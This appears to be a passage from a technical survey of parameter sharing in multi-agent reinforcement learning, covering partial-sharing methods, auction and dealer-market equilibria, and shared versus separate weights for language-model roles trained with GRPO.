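Here *u* and *v* define pattern *j*, *s* is its common strength, *s*ₘₐₓ is the largest strength among the patterns that agents may adjust, and τ is agent *i*'s threshold for that pattern, between 0 and 1. If a pattern has 90% of the largest strength and an agent's threshold is 0.4, the agent uses the pattern at half its common strength. With 30% of the largest strength, the pattern is switched off for that agent. About half of the patterns have no mask and stay the same for everyone. The training algorithm is short:

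1. For each agent, compute the masks from its thresholds and assemble its weights.
2. Compute that agent's learning update, as for any policy.
3. Add a bonus for agents that use different patterns, and a penalty that keeps the patterns from overlapping.
4. Update the patterns, strengths and thresholds together.

Prism stores about 135,000 numbers for a 256-by-256 layer with 16 agents, compared with 1.1 million when every connection has a mask. Kim and colleagues tested it with five seeds on foraging, SMACv2 and MuJoCo, and it was at or near the top in each. It still performed well when they gave every method the same number of weights as a set of separate policies, and then half as many, so its advantage does not come from a larger network. On a four-agent simulated ant, performance dropped substantially without the bonus for using different patterns. Prism has more settings to tune for each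 task than plain sharing, and they tested it only with algorithms that reuse old data, not with MAPPO.

### A common trunk with separate heads

Agents can also share the early layers of a network, the trunk, and have their own final layers, the heads. Gian, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *SDE-HARL*, combine this with grouping and with sequential updates:

1. Group the agents with the method of Christianos and colleagues, and give each group a trunk and each agent a head.
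2. Update all the weights together, using every agent's data.
3. Freeze everything except the heads.
4. Update the heads one agent at a time, skipping any update that is not expected to help.

Because the last stage changes only private weights, one agent's update no longer alters the other agents' policies, as sequential updating requires. The agents also earn a bonus for behavior that reveals which agent they are. Small private networks on the agents' devices first compress the observations and send the result to a server, which runs the trunk and heads. In a test on small computers, this roughly halved the delay before each action.

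Gian and colleagues removed the components one at a time in football and StarCraft. Higher rewards are better.

| Version | Football, 2 agents | Football, 11 agents | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 27 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 1.18 | 1.09 | 11.71 | 11.85 |
| Sharing without groups or bonus | 1.24 | 1.06 | 11.82 | 10.65 |
| Groups, no bonus | 1.38 | 1.32 | 13.62 | 13.41 |
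| Bonus, no groups | 1.52 | 1.55 | 15.75 | 15.64 |
| Groups and bonus | 1.58 | 1.62 | 16.89 | 16.72 |

Sharing without groups or a bonus that rewards agents for being different had almost no effect in small teams and was harmful with 27 agents. Grouping alone raised scores 13% to 21% above those of separate networks. The bonus mattered more than the grouping, but the separate networks did not receive it. Part of the method's lead over separate networks may therefore come from the bonus, which does not require sharing.

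### How much of the gain survives

New methods usually do best in their own authors' experiments, and their lead often shrinks when others run them. Grouping agents before training did well in the tests by Christianos and colleagues. When Kim and Sung ran it on four StarCraft battles, it beat plain sharing in one and matched it or did worse in the other three. Kim and colleagues found that it fell behind in foraging and SMACv2, where the starting situations vary so much that data from random behaviour is a poor basis for grouping. Its results in MuJoCo varied from robot to robot.

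Partial sharing showed a large gain over the better of the two simple options only in the warehouse, where it earned 32.3 against 21.3 with 16 robots. On the landmarks with 15 agents, grouping earned −180 and separate policies −190, a difference well within the spread across seeds. In MMM2, grouping earned 179 and a labelled policy 168. Christianos and colleagues had tuned the simple options too, although on only one task per environment. The main practical advantage of partial sharing is that it comes close to the better simple option without the researcher having to know in advance which one that is. This advantage is smaller if each method needs its own tuning for every task. Hu and colleagues used the same settings throughout for HetDPS, which strengthens their result, while the methods they compared it with all need settings specific to each task.

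### When different behaviour pays at all

Whether agents can behave differently matters only if the team gains from it. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies teams in which each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another turns the scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can earn when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can earn when they all divide it identically.

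Suppose two robots have to guard two doors, and the team's reward is the score of the less well guarded door. The table shows how the gain depends on the rule for scoring a door.

| A door's score | Best identical plan | Best plan with different roles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of the two efforts | Both split evenly, earning ½ | One robot per door, earning 1 | ½ |
| The average effort | Both split evenly, earning ½ | Nothing better than ½ | 0 |
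| The smaller of the two efforts | Both split evenly, earning ½ | Nothing better than ½ | 0 |

With *M* doors and at least as many robots, the gain in the top row is (*M* − 1)/*M*. If the team's reward were instead the score of its best-guarded door, both robots could guard the same door and would gain nothing by differing under any of the three rules.

The general result depends on whether a task's score rises or falls when the agents divide the same total effort less equally. If the score always rises, and the team's reward increases with every task's score, then different roles give a higher reward than identical ones, except possibly where the best identical plan puts everyone on a single task. If the score never rises, different roles cannot help. This agrees with the theorem that interchangeable agents with convex costs lose nothing by using identical policies.

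"Identical" here refers to the agents' actions, not their weights. Two robots that share a policy and each pick a door at random will often choose different doors, so sharing can capture some of the gain from acting differently. If the robots can observe their own positions, sharing can capture all of it. When Amir and colleagues trained agents with limited observations on simulated capture, tag and football tasks, the advantage of different behaviour followed the theory, and it disappeared as they gave the agents richer observations. They also wrote an algorithm that adjusts a task's reward rule to make this advantage as large as possible, and it arrived at the kinds of rules the theory predicts.

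### What predicts whether sharing helps

In both the theory and the benchmarks, the most important factor in whether sharing works is whether agents have to act differently when they observe the same thing. The clearest case is Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where the agents move different limbs. In the version Kim and colleagues used, all agents receive the same observation, so a type-blind policy would send the same command to a front leg and a hind leg. In foraging and StarCraft, good teams mostly go for the same nearby target, and an agent's best action depends largely on what it sees.

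Physical differences between agents don't always predict whether they will learn different policies. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the three kinds of unit in the StarCraft battle MMM drifted towards similar policies. In MMM2, which has the same units but is harder to win, the algorithm grouped the units by kind. A difference in equipment matters once the task is hard enough that the team has to exploit it. The network must also receive some information about the difference, as the robots with the bar showed.

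The performance lost by sharing depends more on the number of agent types than on the number of agents. In the landmark tasks, dividing the totals by the number of agents gives a loss of 14.8 per agent for a labelled policy with three colours, whether there are 15 agents or 30. With five colours and 30 agents, the loss rose to 18.2, and to 24.1 when the colours had very unequal numbers of agents. Separate policies lost about 13 in every case. Unequal groups may increase the loss because the pooled update averages over agents, which gives the largest group the most influence on the common weights.

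More agents make labels harder to use in other tasks. Kim and Sung found that labels helped in StarCraft battles with five and eight agents, but with 27 agents, and in MMM2, they did not improve the result and slowed training. But more agents also produce more shared data, and in the warehouse this effect was larger. When the number of robots increased from 4 to 16, the reward per robot rose from 0.6 to 1.3 with a shared, labelled policy and fell from 0.7 to almost zero with separate policies.

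Sharing often helps by speeding up learning, an advantage that can disappear with longer training. In foraging, separate policies needed many more samples than grouped ones, though Christianos and colleagues thought the separate policies might eventually have caught up. In the corridor, however, separate policies learned faster because the shared policy had to learn to tell two identical robots apart.

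With sparse rewards, time alone may not be enough, and the evidence on sharing is mixed. Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing helped most when rewards were sparse. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, controlled how differently the agents behaved and found that diverse teams were better at finding cooperative solutions under sparse rewards. Diverse teams also kept skills that helped them recover from repeated disruptions. Both results can hold, depending on the task. If any single robot can earn the reward, as in the warehouse, the problem is that successes are rare, and sharing lets every agent learn from each one. If the reward requires several agents to do different things at once, agents that behave alike may never find it.

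## Auctions, dealer markets and simulated economies checked against known or measured outcomes

Benchmark scores rarely show whether agents have reached an equilibrium. For some auctions, economists have derived the equilibrium bids, so researchers can compare them directly with the bids a network learned. Nobody can derive the equilibrium of a large simulated market, but researchers can adjust the simulation until it reproduces chosen outcomes, such as a dealer's market share. This is a weaker test, because a simulation can match those outcomes through mechanisms that differ from the real market's.

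### An auction with a known answer

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose two bidders have private values for the item, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A bidder's type is its value, and its supertype is the uniform distribution. A higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit from each win.

If the rival always bids a fraction *c* of its value, a bid of *b* wins when the rival's value is below *b*/*c*, which happens with probability *b*/*c* for any *b* up to *c*. A bidder with value *v* therefore expects

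$$\frac{b}{c}\,(v-b)$$

The derivative, (*v* − 2*b*)/*c*, is zero when *b* = *v*/2. A bidder's best response to a rival that bids half its value is therefore to bid half its own, so it is a symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibrium for both to do this. With *N* bidders, the same calculation gives a bid of (*N* − 1)/*N* times the value, or 90% of the value with ten bidders.

Each of the two bidders earns 1/6 on average at this equilibrium, and the seller receives 1/3. A policy that doesn't see the bidder's value would treat the item as worth the average value, 1/2. Two bidders using such a policy would outbid each other until both offered 1/2. They would then make no profit on average, and the item would go to the bidder who values it less half the time. A shared network can reach the auction's equilibrium only if it receives the bidder's value as an input.

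### Training a network to bid

Auctions are difficult for gradient methods because a bidder's payoff jumps at the lowest winning bid. A bidder that has just won would have earned slightly more with a slightly lower bid, while for one that has just lost, a slightly different bid would usually have changed nothing. A network that learns only from these small changes keeps lowering its bids, because they leave out the extra auctions that a higher bid would win. Against a rival that bids half its value, the expected payoff of a bidder with value *v* and bid *b* changes at a rate of 2*v* − 4*b* as the bid rises, but the rates within single auctions average −2*b*.

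In 2021, Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, avoided this with an evolution strategy. Each update works as follows:

1. Play about 131,000 auctions with the current network and record the bidder's average payoff.
2. Make 64 copies of the network and add random noise to each copy's weights.
3. Let each copy bid in place of one bidder while its opponents keep the current network.
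4. Move the weights towards the copies that earned more than the current network.

Only one bidder uses the altered weights, so this estimates the gradient of a bidder's payoff with respect to its own policy. If both bidders bid a fraction *c* of their values, the gradient is (1 − 2*c*)/(3*c*), so training raises *c* when it is below one half and lowers it when it is above. If both bidders used the altered weights, each would expect a payoff of (1 − *c*)/3, and training would lead them to collude by bidding almost nothing.

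This distinction weakens the paper's convergence argument. Bichler and colleagues treat each bidder's payoff when all use the same strategy as a potential function, and conclude that a shared network converges to a local equilibrium of a restricted game in which everyone must bid alike. In the two-bidder auction, that payoff is (1 − *c*)/3, which is highest at the collusive outcome, *c* = 0. Their algorithm finds the equilibrium bids because it doesn't maximize this function. The better evidence for the method is therefore how closely its bids match known equilibria.

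### How close the bids came

Bichler and colleagues measured the error by having a trained network bid against opponents that used the exact equilibrium strategy. The table shows how much less the network earned than the equilibrium strategy would have in first-price auctions, averaged over ten runs of 20,000 updates each.

| Bidders | Uniform values | Uniform values, risk-averse bidders | Values from a bell curve |
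|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 0.06% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 0.34% | 0.12% | 1.29% |
| 10 | 0.84% | 1.00% | 3.14% |

The networks did worst when bidders' values followed a bell curve, where very high and very low values are rare, so training offers little practice with them. Bichler and colleagues do not say for each result whether the bidders shared one network or trained identical ones separately, so the results are stronger evidence for the learning method than for sharing. They first trained the networks to bid the bidders' true values, because some random starting points, such as those where a bidder never wins, can prevent learning.

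Lost payoff is a lenient measure, because payoffs change little near the best bid. A bidder that offered 45% of its value instead of 50% would lose only 1% of its payoff. Bichler and colleagues therefore also measured how far the bids were from equilibrium. In an auction where three bidders had noisy information about an item worth the same to all of them, the typical error in the bids was 0.009, for an item worth between 0 and 1.

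Four bidders competed for four identical units under a pricing rule that makes it optimal to bid one's true value for each unit. The trained bidders lost only 0.6% of their payoff, but the typical error in their bids was 0.14. No bidder ever won all four units during training, so the networks learned to bid nothing for the fourth. This barely reduced their payoff against the opponents they met, but it could reduce it much more against opponents that bid low enough for one bidder to win all four units.

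Bichler and colleagues also ran a test that does not require a known equilibrium. They kept all the other bidders on the trained strategy, tried 1,024 alternative bids for each of 4,096 sampled values, and recorded how much the trained strategy lost relative to the best alternative. In an approximate equilibrium, this loss is small. In the common-value auction, the estimated loss was 2.5%, although the loss against the exact equilibrium was about zero. Part of this gap is probably bias, because the best of many noisy estimates tends to look better than it is. In the four-unit first-price auction, whose equilibrium is unknown, the estimated loss was 7.2%.

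These are averages over all the values a bidder might have, so a few rare types can lose a lot even when the average loss is small. Similarly, one agent could gain a lot by deviating from a shared equilibrium even when the equilibrium's ε is small.

Li and Wellman (2021), in *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, searched for the equilibrium with one network shared by all bidders, which takes a bidder's value as input. An inner training loop searches for the strategy that best exploits this network, and an outer loop changes the network to reduce the exploiter's gain. This takes a lot of computation because every outer step requires a new exploiter. However, the method directly seeks a strategy that nobody can exploit, whereas self-play improves against its own latest version and may cycle.

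Li and Wellman tested the method on auctions in which the winner pays the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. With *N* bidders, the equilibrium bids are (*N* − 1)/*N*, 1 and (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 2) times the bidder's value, so three bidders in a third-price auction should each bid twice their value. The learned bids followed these lines closely in a plot, but Li and Wellman give no error figures. The method did not reproduce the known equilibrium of more complex games such as the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. With two bidders and values between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid there follows the curve *v*²/2, where *v* is the bidder's value.

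### Bidders of different kinds

In these tests all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* (2023) points out that most real auction markets have several classes of bidders with different value distributions and strategies.

A shared network may need a bidder's supertype, such as a label for weak or strong, as well as its value to reach the equilibrium of a first-price auction. Suppose a weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's is uniform between 0 and 2. At equilibrium, a weak bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.67, but a strong bidder with the same value bids only 0.43. The weak bidder faces a rival that usually values the item more, so it has to bid closer to its own value. A shared network that sees only the value must make the same bid for both, while one that also sees the supertype can bid differently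 for each.

*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) reports that the method of Bichler and colleagues later also found equilibria for asymmetric bidders and for two-sided markets, which have infinitely many equilibria. In such markets, a match with one known equilibrium is less informative because a different outcome might be just as valid.

Sharing can also determine which equilibrium the bidders reach. In one equilibrium of a second-price auction, one bidder always bids the highest possible value and the others always bid zero, whatever the item is worth to them. A shared network without labels to distinguish bidders cannot learn this, because bidders with the same value must bid the same. Bichler and colleagues regard such equilibria as unnatural, so sharing helps here by excluding them.

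Bichler and colleagues' main experiments have two local bidders, who each want one item, and a global bidder, who wants both. The local bidders win if their bids together exceed the global bidder's, so each hopes the other will pay most of the cost. The two local bidders are interchangeable and can share one strategy, but the global bidder needs its own. Under four pricing rules with a known equilibrium, the learned strategies lost at most 0.1%, and the typical error in the bids was between 0.008 and 0.021. Bichler and colleagues then applied the method to cases with no known equilibrium. They found that risk-averse local bidders leave less of the cost to each other, so the items more often go to those who value them most.

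Learned strategies can also fail because some games have no equilibrium in which each type has a single fixed bid. To handle such games, *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient* describes a method that lets networks randomise. It also describes a method that divides values and bids into steps and learns a probability for each combination. This second method uses no neural network, so agreement between the two would be evidence that a result does not come from the network's design.

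### Fitting a market to chosen outcomes

In 2020, Vadori and colleagues worked with chosen outcomes rather than known equilibria, using a simulated market in which 5 or 10 merchants trade a good, such as coffee, with 500 customers. At each moment, a customer is equally likely to want to buy or sell. The customers are divided into ten clusters of 50, numbered by the quantity each customer trades. Everyone can also trade at public reference prices, so a merchant with worse prices gets no business.

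Each merchant chooses how far to set its buying and selling prices from the reference prices, and how much of its stock to trade at the reference facility. It earns profit on its trades but incurs a penalty for holding a large stock. It cannot see its rivals' prices.

A merchant's type consists of the fraction of customers it can reach in each cluster and the strength of its dislike of large stocks. The first merchant has its own supertype, and the others share a second. Each supertype has 12 parameters: ten probabilities of being connected to a customer, one for each cluster, and the mean and spread of the dislike of large stocks. The first merchant's spread is fixed at zero, which leaves 23 parameters to adjust. Three of the five experiments adjusted only 20.

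| Merchants | Parameters | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | Nine percentiles of the first merchant's trade sizes, and minimum market shares for it and for all merchants together |
| 5 | 20 | The same, plus nine percentiles of the other merchants' trade sizes |
| 10 | 20 | As in the row above |
| 10 | 23 | First merchant's share 25%, all merchants together at least 80% |
| 5 | 23 | First merchant's share 40%, all merchants together 80% |

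The obvious way to find suitable parameters is to choose some, train the merchants until their behaviour settles, compare the results with the targets, and start again with new parameters. This requires a complete training run for every guess. Vadori and colleagues instead train a second learner, the calibrator, at the same time as the merchants:

1. The calibrator observes the current supertypes and proposes a change to them, which differs between the 90 episodes that run in parallel.
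2. The merchants draw their types from the new supertypes and trade, all using the shared policy.
3. The shared policy learns from the merchants' rewards.
4. The calibrator learns from a score that rises as the outcomes approach the targets, and it learns more slowly than the merchants.

The calibrator's slower pace is meant to let the merchants come close to an equilibrium for the current supertypes before those supertypes change much. In theory, its step size must become negligible relative to the merchants'. Vadori and colleagues list only one learning rate in their settings, so in practice the smooth changes may come more from their limit on how far each update can move a policy.

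For the fourth experiment the score is

$$\frac{1}{1+|0.25-m_1|+\max(0.8-m,\,0)}$$

where *m*₁ is the first merchant's market share and *m* is the total for all merchants. A perfect fit scores 1. A first merchant with 20% and a total of 70% would score 0.87, and a market in which no customer traded with any merchant would still score 0.49. High scores on this scale are therefore easier to reach than they appear.

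### Comparison with Bayesian optimisation

Vadori and colleagues compared the calibrator with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters and uses it to choose the next set to try. Bayesian optimisation changed the supertypes every 100 training updates. When they changed them about every ten updates instead, the shared policy could not adapt fast enough and the merchants sometimes stopped trading.

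The calibrator came closer to the targets on average, in less time and with smoother changes. A version of the calibrator that chose new supertypes outright, without seeing the current ones, did much worse than the version that adjusted them step by step. These results come from training curves for one simulated market, and they show only that the calibrator did better on this task than one version of the alternative.

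The fourth experiment produced the most useful evidence about equilibria. Under Bayesian optimisation, the first merchant's reward settled at a negative value. A merchant can always earn zero by doing nothing, so the market was not in equilibrium, and we can conclude this without knowing what the equilibrium is. Vadori and colleagues attribute the losses to large jumps in the supertypes, which left the policy too little time to adapt. Neither of the experiment's targets concerned profit, so a good fit to both would not have ruled out such losses.

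The check can rule out an equilibrium but cannot confirm one, because a merchant with positive profit might still be able to earn more with a different policy. Vadori and colleagues did not report training one merchant separately against the others, which would have tested this.

### Many markets can fit the same data

A simulation may have the wrong types even if it is in equilibrium and reproduces every target. In the earlier market, two sellers each charge 4 or 6, and each has a cost of 0 with probability *r* and a cost of 2 otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium for any *r* below one half, sellers with a cost of 2 charge 4 just often enough that each seller charges 4 half the time overall.

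An economist who observed only prices could not tell whether no sellers had low costs or 40% did. A calibrator with the target "half of all prices are 4" would match it exactly for any share *r* of low-cost sellers up to one half, so its estimate would depend on where it started. Average profit would identify *r*, because it is 12 + 12*r* per seller.

The same target can also be met without an equilibrium. If every seller chose its price by tossing a coin, half of all prices would be 4, but a seller with a cost of 0 would earn 21 on average when it could earn 24 by always charging 4.

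The last two dealer-market experiments fit 23 parameters to two targets, so many combinations must fit about equally well. Vadori and colleagues mention in their 2022 paper that a dealer's market share can rise because its competitors become more averse to risk, even if the dealer doesn't change. The targets on trade sizes are more informative. A merchant whose trades are mostly of 8, 9 or 10 units must be connected mainly to customers who trade those quantities, so this kind of target restricts the connection probabilities. It restricts the estimate of a merchant's dislike of holding stock much less.

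The researchers chose round numbers as targets, and neither paper traces them to a particular real market. The experiments show that a calibrator can steer a shared policy towards specified outcomes. They do not test whether the calibrated market would predict something it had not been fitted to, such as what happens when a dealer leaves.

### What the currency dealers learned

The 2022 study replaces the merchants with dealers in a currency market and lets the clients learn too. All dealers share one policy and all clients share another. Some clients seek profit, and others need to buy or sell a certain amount regardless of cost.

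A dealer that has bought more currency than it wants can hedge by selling some of it on an exchange and paying the exchange's costs. It can also skew its prices, lowering both its buying and selling prices so that clients buy from it and sell elsewhere. For example, it might move from buying at 99 and selling at 101 to buying at 98.5 and selling at 100.5. Skewing gives up some profit on each sale but avoids the exchange's costs.

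Vadori and colleagues trained three dealers, 12 clients with fixed trading needs and two profit-seeking clients, while randomly varying the first dealer's risk aversion, its connections to each kind of client, and the weight it put on profit rather than market share. After training, they set these features to chosen values, ran 100 episodes for each setting, and recorded how the first dealer behaved.

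| Feature that increases | Skewing | Hedging | Time to clear the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | More | More | Shorter |
| Weight on profit | Less | Less | Longer |
| Connections to clients with fixed needs | More | Less | Shorter |
| Connections to profit-seeking clients | More | More | Longer |

In the third row, the two methods move in opposite directions. Clients with fixed needs trade all the time and care little about the price, so a dealer with many of them can pass its inventory on to them and needs the exchange less. It also offers better prices, which it can afford because these clients are profitable. A dealer with many profit-seeking clients offers worse prices and hedges more, yet still earns less profit and has a smaller market share.

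A single network that received the dealer's type learned all these responses without being programmed to produce them. This is good evidence that a type input can produce a range of sensible behaviour without a separate network for each dealer. There is weaker evidence that the behaviour is an equilibrium. The game is too complex to solve, so Vadori and colleagues checked that rewards had levelled off, but rewards can also level off when one agent would still gain by deviating. Their explanations of the patterns are plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the results and did not compare the patterns with records of real dealers.

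The table also doesn't show what would happen if a dealer became permanently more risk-averse. The other dealers trained against the whole range of types that the first might have, so their policy suits that mixture. If the first dealer always had a risk aversion of 2, further training could lead its competitors to different prices, which would then change its own best response. To find out, researchers would have to fix the new supertype, continue training, and compare the two equilibria.

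### An economy with a tax planner

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar arrangement for a simulated economy. Vadori and colleagues describe it as a shared policy for workers who earn individual rewards and pay tax, alongside a second learner that sets the taxes. Like the calibrator, this tax planner changes the conditions under which the shared policy learns. But workers can respond to taxes directly because taxes are public, whereas a merchant sees only its own type and has to infer changes in its rivals from the trade it receives.

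The calibrator is trained to reproduce given outcomes, while the planner is trained to find taxes that improve equality and productivity, so there are no target outcomes to compare the planner's economy with. The planner's result still depends on the workers being close to equilibrium. If some workers could earn more by working less or differently, the apparent benefit of a tax might disappear once they learned to do so. Training one worker of each skill level separately, with the taxes and everyone else's policy held fixed, would show whether any could earn more.

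## Language models that play several roles with one set of weights

The dealers' shared network had to learn from rewards what each part of a dealer's type meant. A large language model has already learned from text what testers and planners do, so researchers can turn one model into several agents by giving it different prompts. For example, one prompt can ask the model to write code and another can ask it to write tests, and the two agents then exchange results for a few rounds. The role prompt serves as the type input, and a model that plays every role is a shared policy.

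Several studies have trained such groups by reinforcement learning, with either one set of weights for all roles or a separate set for each. They mostly report accuracy, so they show which arrangement solves more problems after a given amount of training but provide little evidence about equilibria. Because the runs are expensive, some comparisons rest on a single run per setting, and the models are small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

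### Training a group of prompted roles

Most of these studies use GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. One round of training works as follows:

1. Have the model play each role in turn, using that role's prompt, until the group produces a final answer.
2. Repeat this several times for each problem and score every attempt, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
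3. Compute the advantage of each output, which is its reward minus the average reward of comparable outputs, divided by their standard deviation.
4. Make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Outputs from the successful attempt then have an advantage of 1.73, and the others −0.58. Writing *g*ᵣ for the resulting gradient of role *r*, the two arrangements differ only in the last step:

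$$\text{shared: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_r g_r \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r + \alpha\, g_r$$

Comparing rewards across roles can mislead training. If testers usually earn 0.8 and coders 0.2, the comparison would reinforce nearly everything the testers write, good or bad. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, therefore compare only outputs from the same role, in the same round, to the same prompt. Without this restriction, training lowered an 8-billion-weight model's score on the programming benchmark CodeContests from 17.6% to 10.3%. With it, the score after training was 18.1%.

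To obtain comparable outputs, Zhao and colleagues sample four candidates at every turn and continue the episode from the one with the highest reward. Each role therefore trains with better partners than it will have after training, because their outputs are the best of four attempts. Strictly, the update is no longer the own-policy gradient against the current shared policy.

Roles can have separate trained weights without having separate models. Researchers often freeze the original model and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In LoRA, the most common kind, a layer's weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices whose smaller dimension is the adapter's rank. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank of 64 adds about 524,000 weights to the existing 16.8 million, or 3%. Sharing one adapter among the roles therefore saves little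 memory over giving each role its own. Separate adapters also differ from the partial sharing in earlier sections, because the common weights stay frozen and the roles pool no experience through them.

### Games, planning, code and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of roles using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights. In coding, a coder and a tester revised their work until the tests passed. In mathematics, one agent reasoned directly and another wrote programs, until their answers agreed. In games and planning, one agent wrote a program to find a solution, and the other checked its output and chose the moves. Each role's reward combined the group's result with a score for its own work, so the roles' interests only partly overlapped. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

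| Benchmark | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Path planning | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
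| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Separate weights did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons, and shared weights in four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the task. They argue that coders and testers gain from separation because they do different work, whereas both mathematical roles require reasoning and can learn from each other's data. The coding results fit this account. The mathematical results fit it less well, because at 8 billion weights the separate roles were ahead on both AIME contests. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so the gap of 3.4 points between the smaller models on AIME 2024 amounts to one problem.

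Most of these differences are small compared with the effect of training the roles together. On path planning, the smaller model solved 10% of problems when it played both roles without training, and 11% after training as a single agent. Two agents that each trained alone and then worked together solved 16%.

In a further test on the same task, Zhao and colleagues swapped the two roles' separately trained weights, and accuracy fell from 96% to 6%, so the two sets had specialised. But the shared model also reached 96%, which shows that one set of weights can hold both skills when the prompt indicates which to use. Labelled sharing in small networks can do this in principle but often fails in practice. The prompted model has an advantage because it already behaves differently as a tester and as a coder before reinforcement learning starts.

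### How output length divides a shared model's gradient

A larger comparison comes from Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics and code, in three workflows:

- Revision: a generator answers, and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back, for up to three attempts in mathematics.
- Voting: three voters answer independently, and an aggregator produces the final answer from theirs.
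- Planning: an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

Every role received the same reward, 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so these are common-payoff games. In the separate arrangement, the three voters still shared one adapter and the three workers shared another, which corresponds to training one policy per group. The table gives the best accuracy on 1,412 mathematics problems within 300 training steps. The last column is for a model that trained alone to solve problems and then played every role in the untrained workflow.

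| Workflow | Model size | Shared | Separate | Lone solver in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 0.6B | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| Revision | 1.7B | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Revision | 4B | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Voting | 0.6B | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Voting | 1.7B | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Voting | 4B | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Planning | 0.6B | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Planning | 1.7B | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
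| Planning | 4B | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

Separate adapters reached a higher peak in eight of the nine cases and usually learned faster. When Zeng and colleagues compared code runs of similar length, separate adapters were clearly ahead only for revision at the two smaller sizes. The lone solver, which also uses a single set of weights for every role, matched or beat the trained voting and planning workflows. In those workflows, a shared policy trained on the main task alone therefore did at least as well as one trained in all the roles.

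Each setting was run once, and the best checkpoint was chosen by its score on the same problems used for the table. Peak scores also don't show later declines. At 1.7 billion weights, separate voting fell from 50.9% to 40.7% by step 300, when the shared model reached 46.5%, its highest score up to that point.

To find out why the shared models learned slowly, Zeng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient came from each role. Their training loss, like that of many GRPO implementations, averages over the tokens (the words and word fragments) of each output, and then over outputs:

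$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \ell_{k,t}$$

Here *T*ₖ is the length of output *k* in tokens, and ℓ is the loss on one token. In the derivation of the pooled update, an agent's contribution is instead a sum over its actions, which here are tokens. Dividing by the length turns the update into a weighted average of the roles' own-policy gradients, with more weight on roles with shorter outputs.

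The effect is large when the lengths differ. In the voting workflow at 1.7 billion weights, the aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens and the voters' 2,241, so each aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as a voter token. The aggregator writes one output in four, but it accounted for between 76% and 90% of the gradient, and for more than 90% at 4 billion weights. On code, where the two roles' outputs are similar in length, its share was between 15% and 33%.

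The averaging has this effect because token gradients partly cancel, and they cancel more in longer outputs. If token gradients were equally large and pointed in unrelated directions, the size of their average would be inversely proportional to the square root of the output's length. With the lengths above, the aggregator would then have about 68% of the gradient, not far below the measured range.

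Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying each output's loss by the average output length for its role, which roughly undoes the division. They compared runs in pairs and counted the steps each took to reach 90% of the smaller of the pair's two improvements. The reweighted shared model took 136 steps and the ordinary one 281. In another comparison with the ordinary shared model, separate adapters took 109 steps.

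But the reweighting closed only 56% of the early gap between the shared and separate voters' own accuracy, so unequal gradient shares explain only part of the slow learning. The reweighted model also became unstable. Its accuracy fell from a peak of 49.2% to 34.7%, near the untrained workflow's 31.2%. The ordinary shared model lost less than one point after its peak.

Voters with a separate adapter declined for a related reason. Their adapter took three update steps in each round, one for each voter, and drifted towards longer and more random outputs. When Zeng and colleagues combined the three steps into one, the workflow kept improving to 60.9%, above the 53.9% of a model that trained and answered alone. This is the best voting result, and it comes from separate adapters. But they did not try fewer, larger steps with the shared model, whose adapter took four per round, so the comparison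 does not isolate the effect of sharing.

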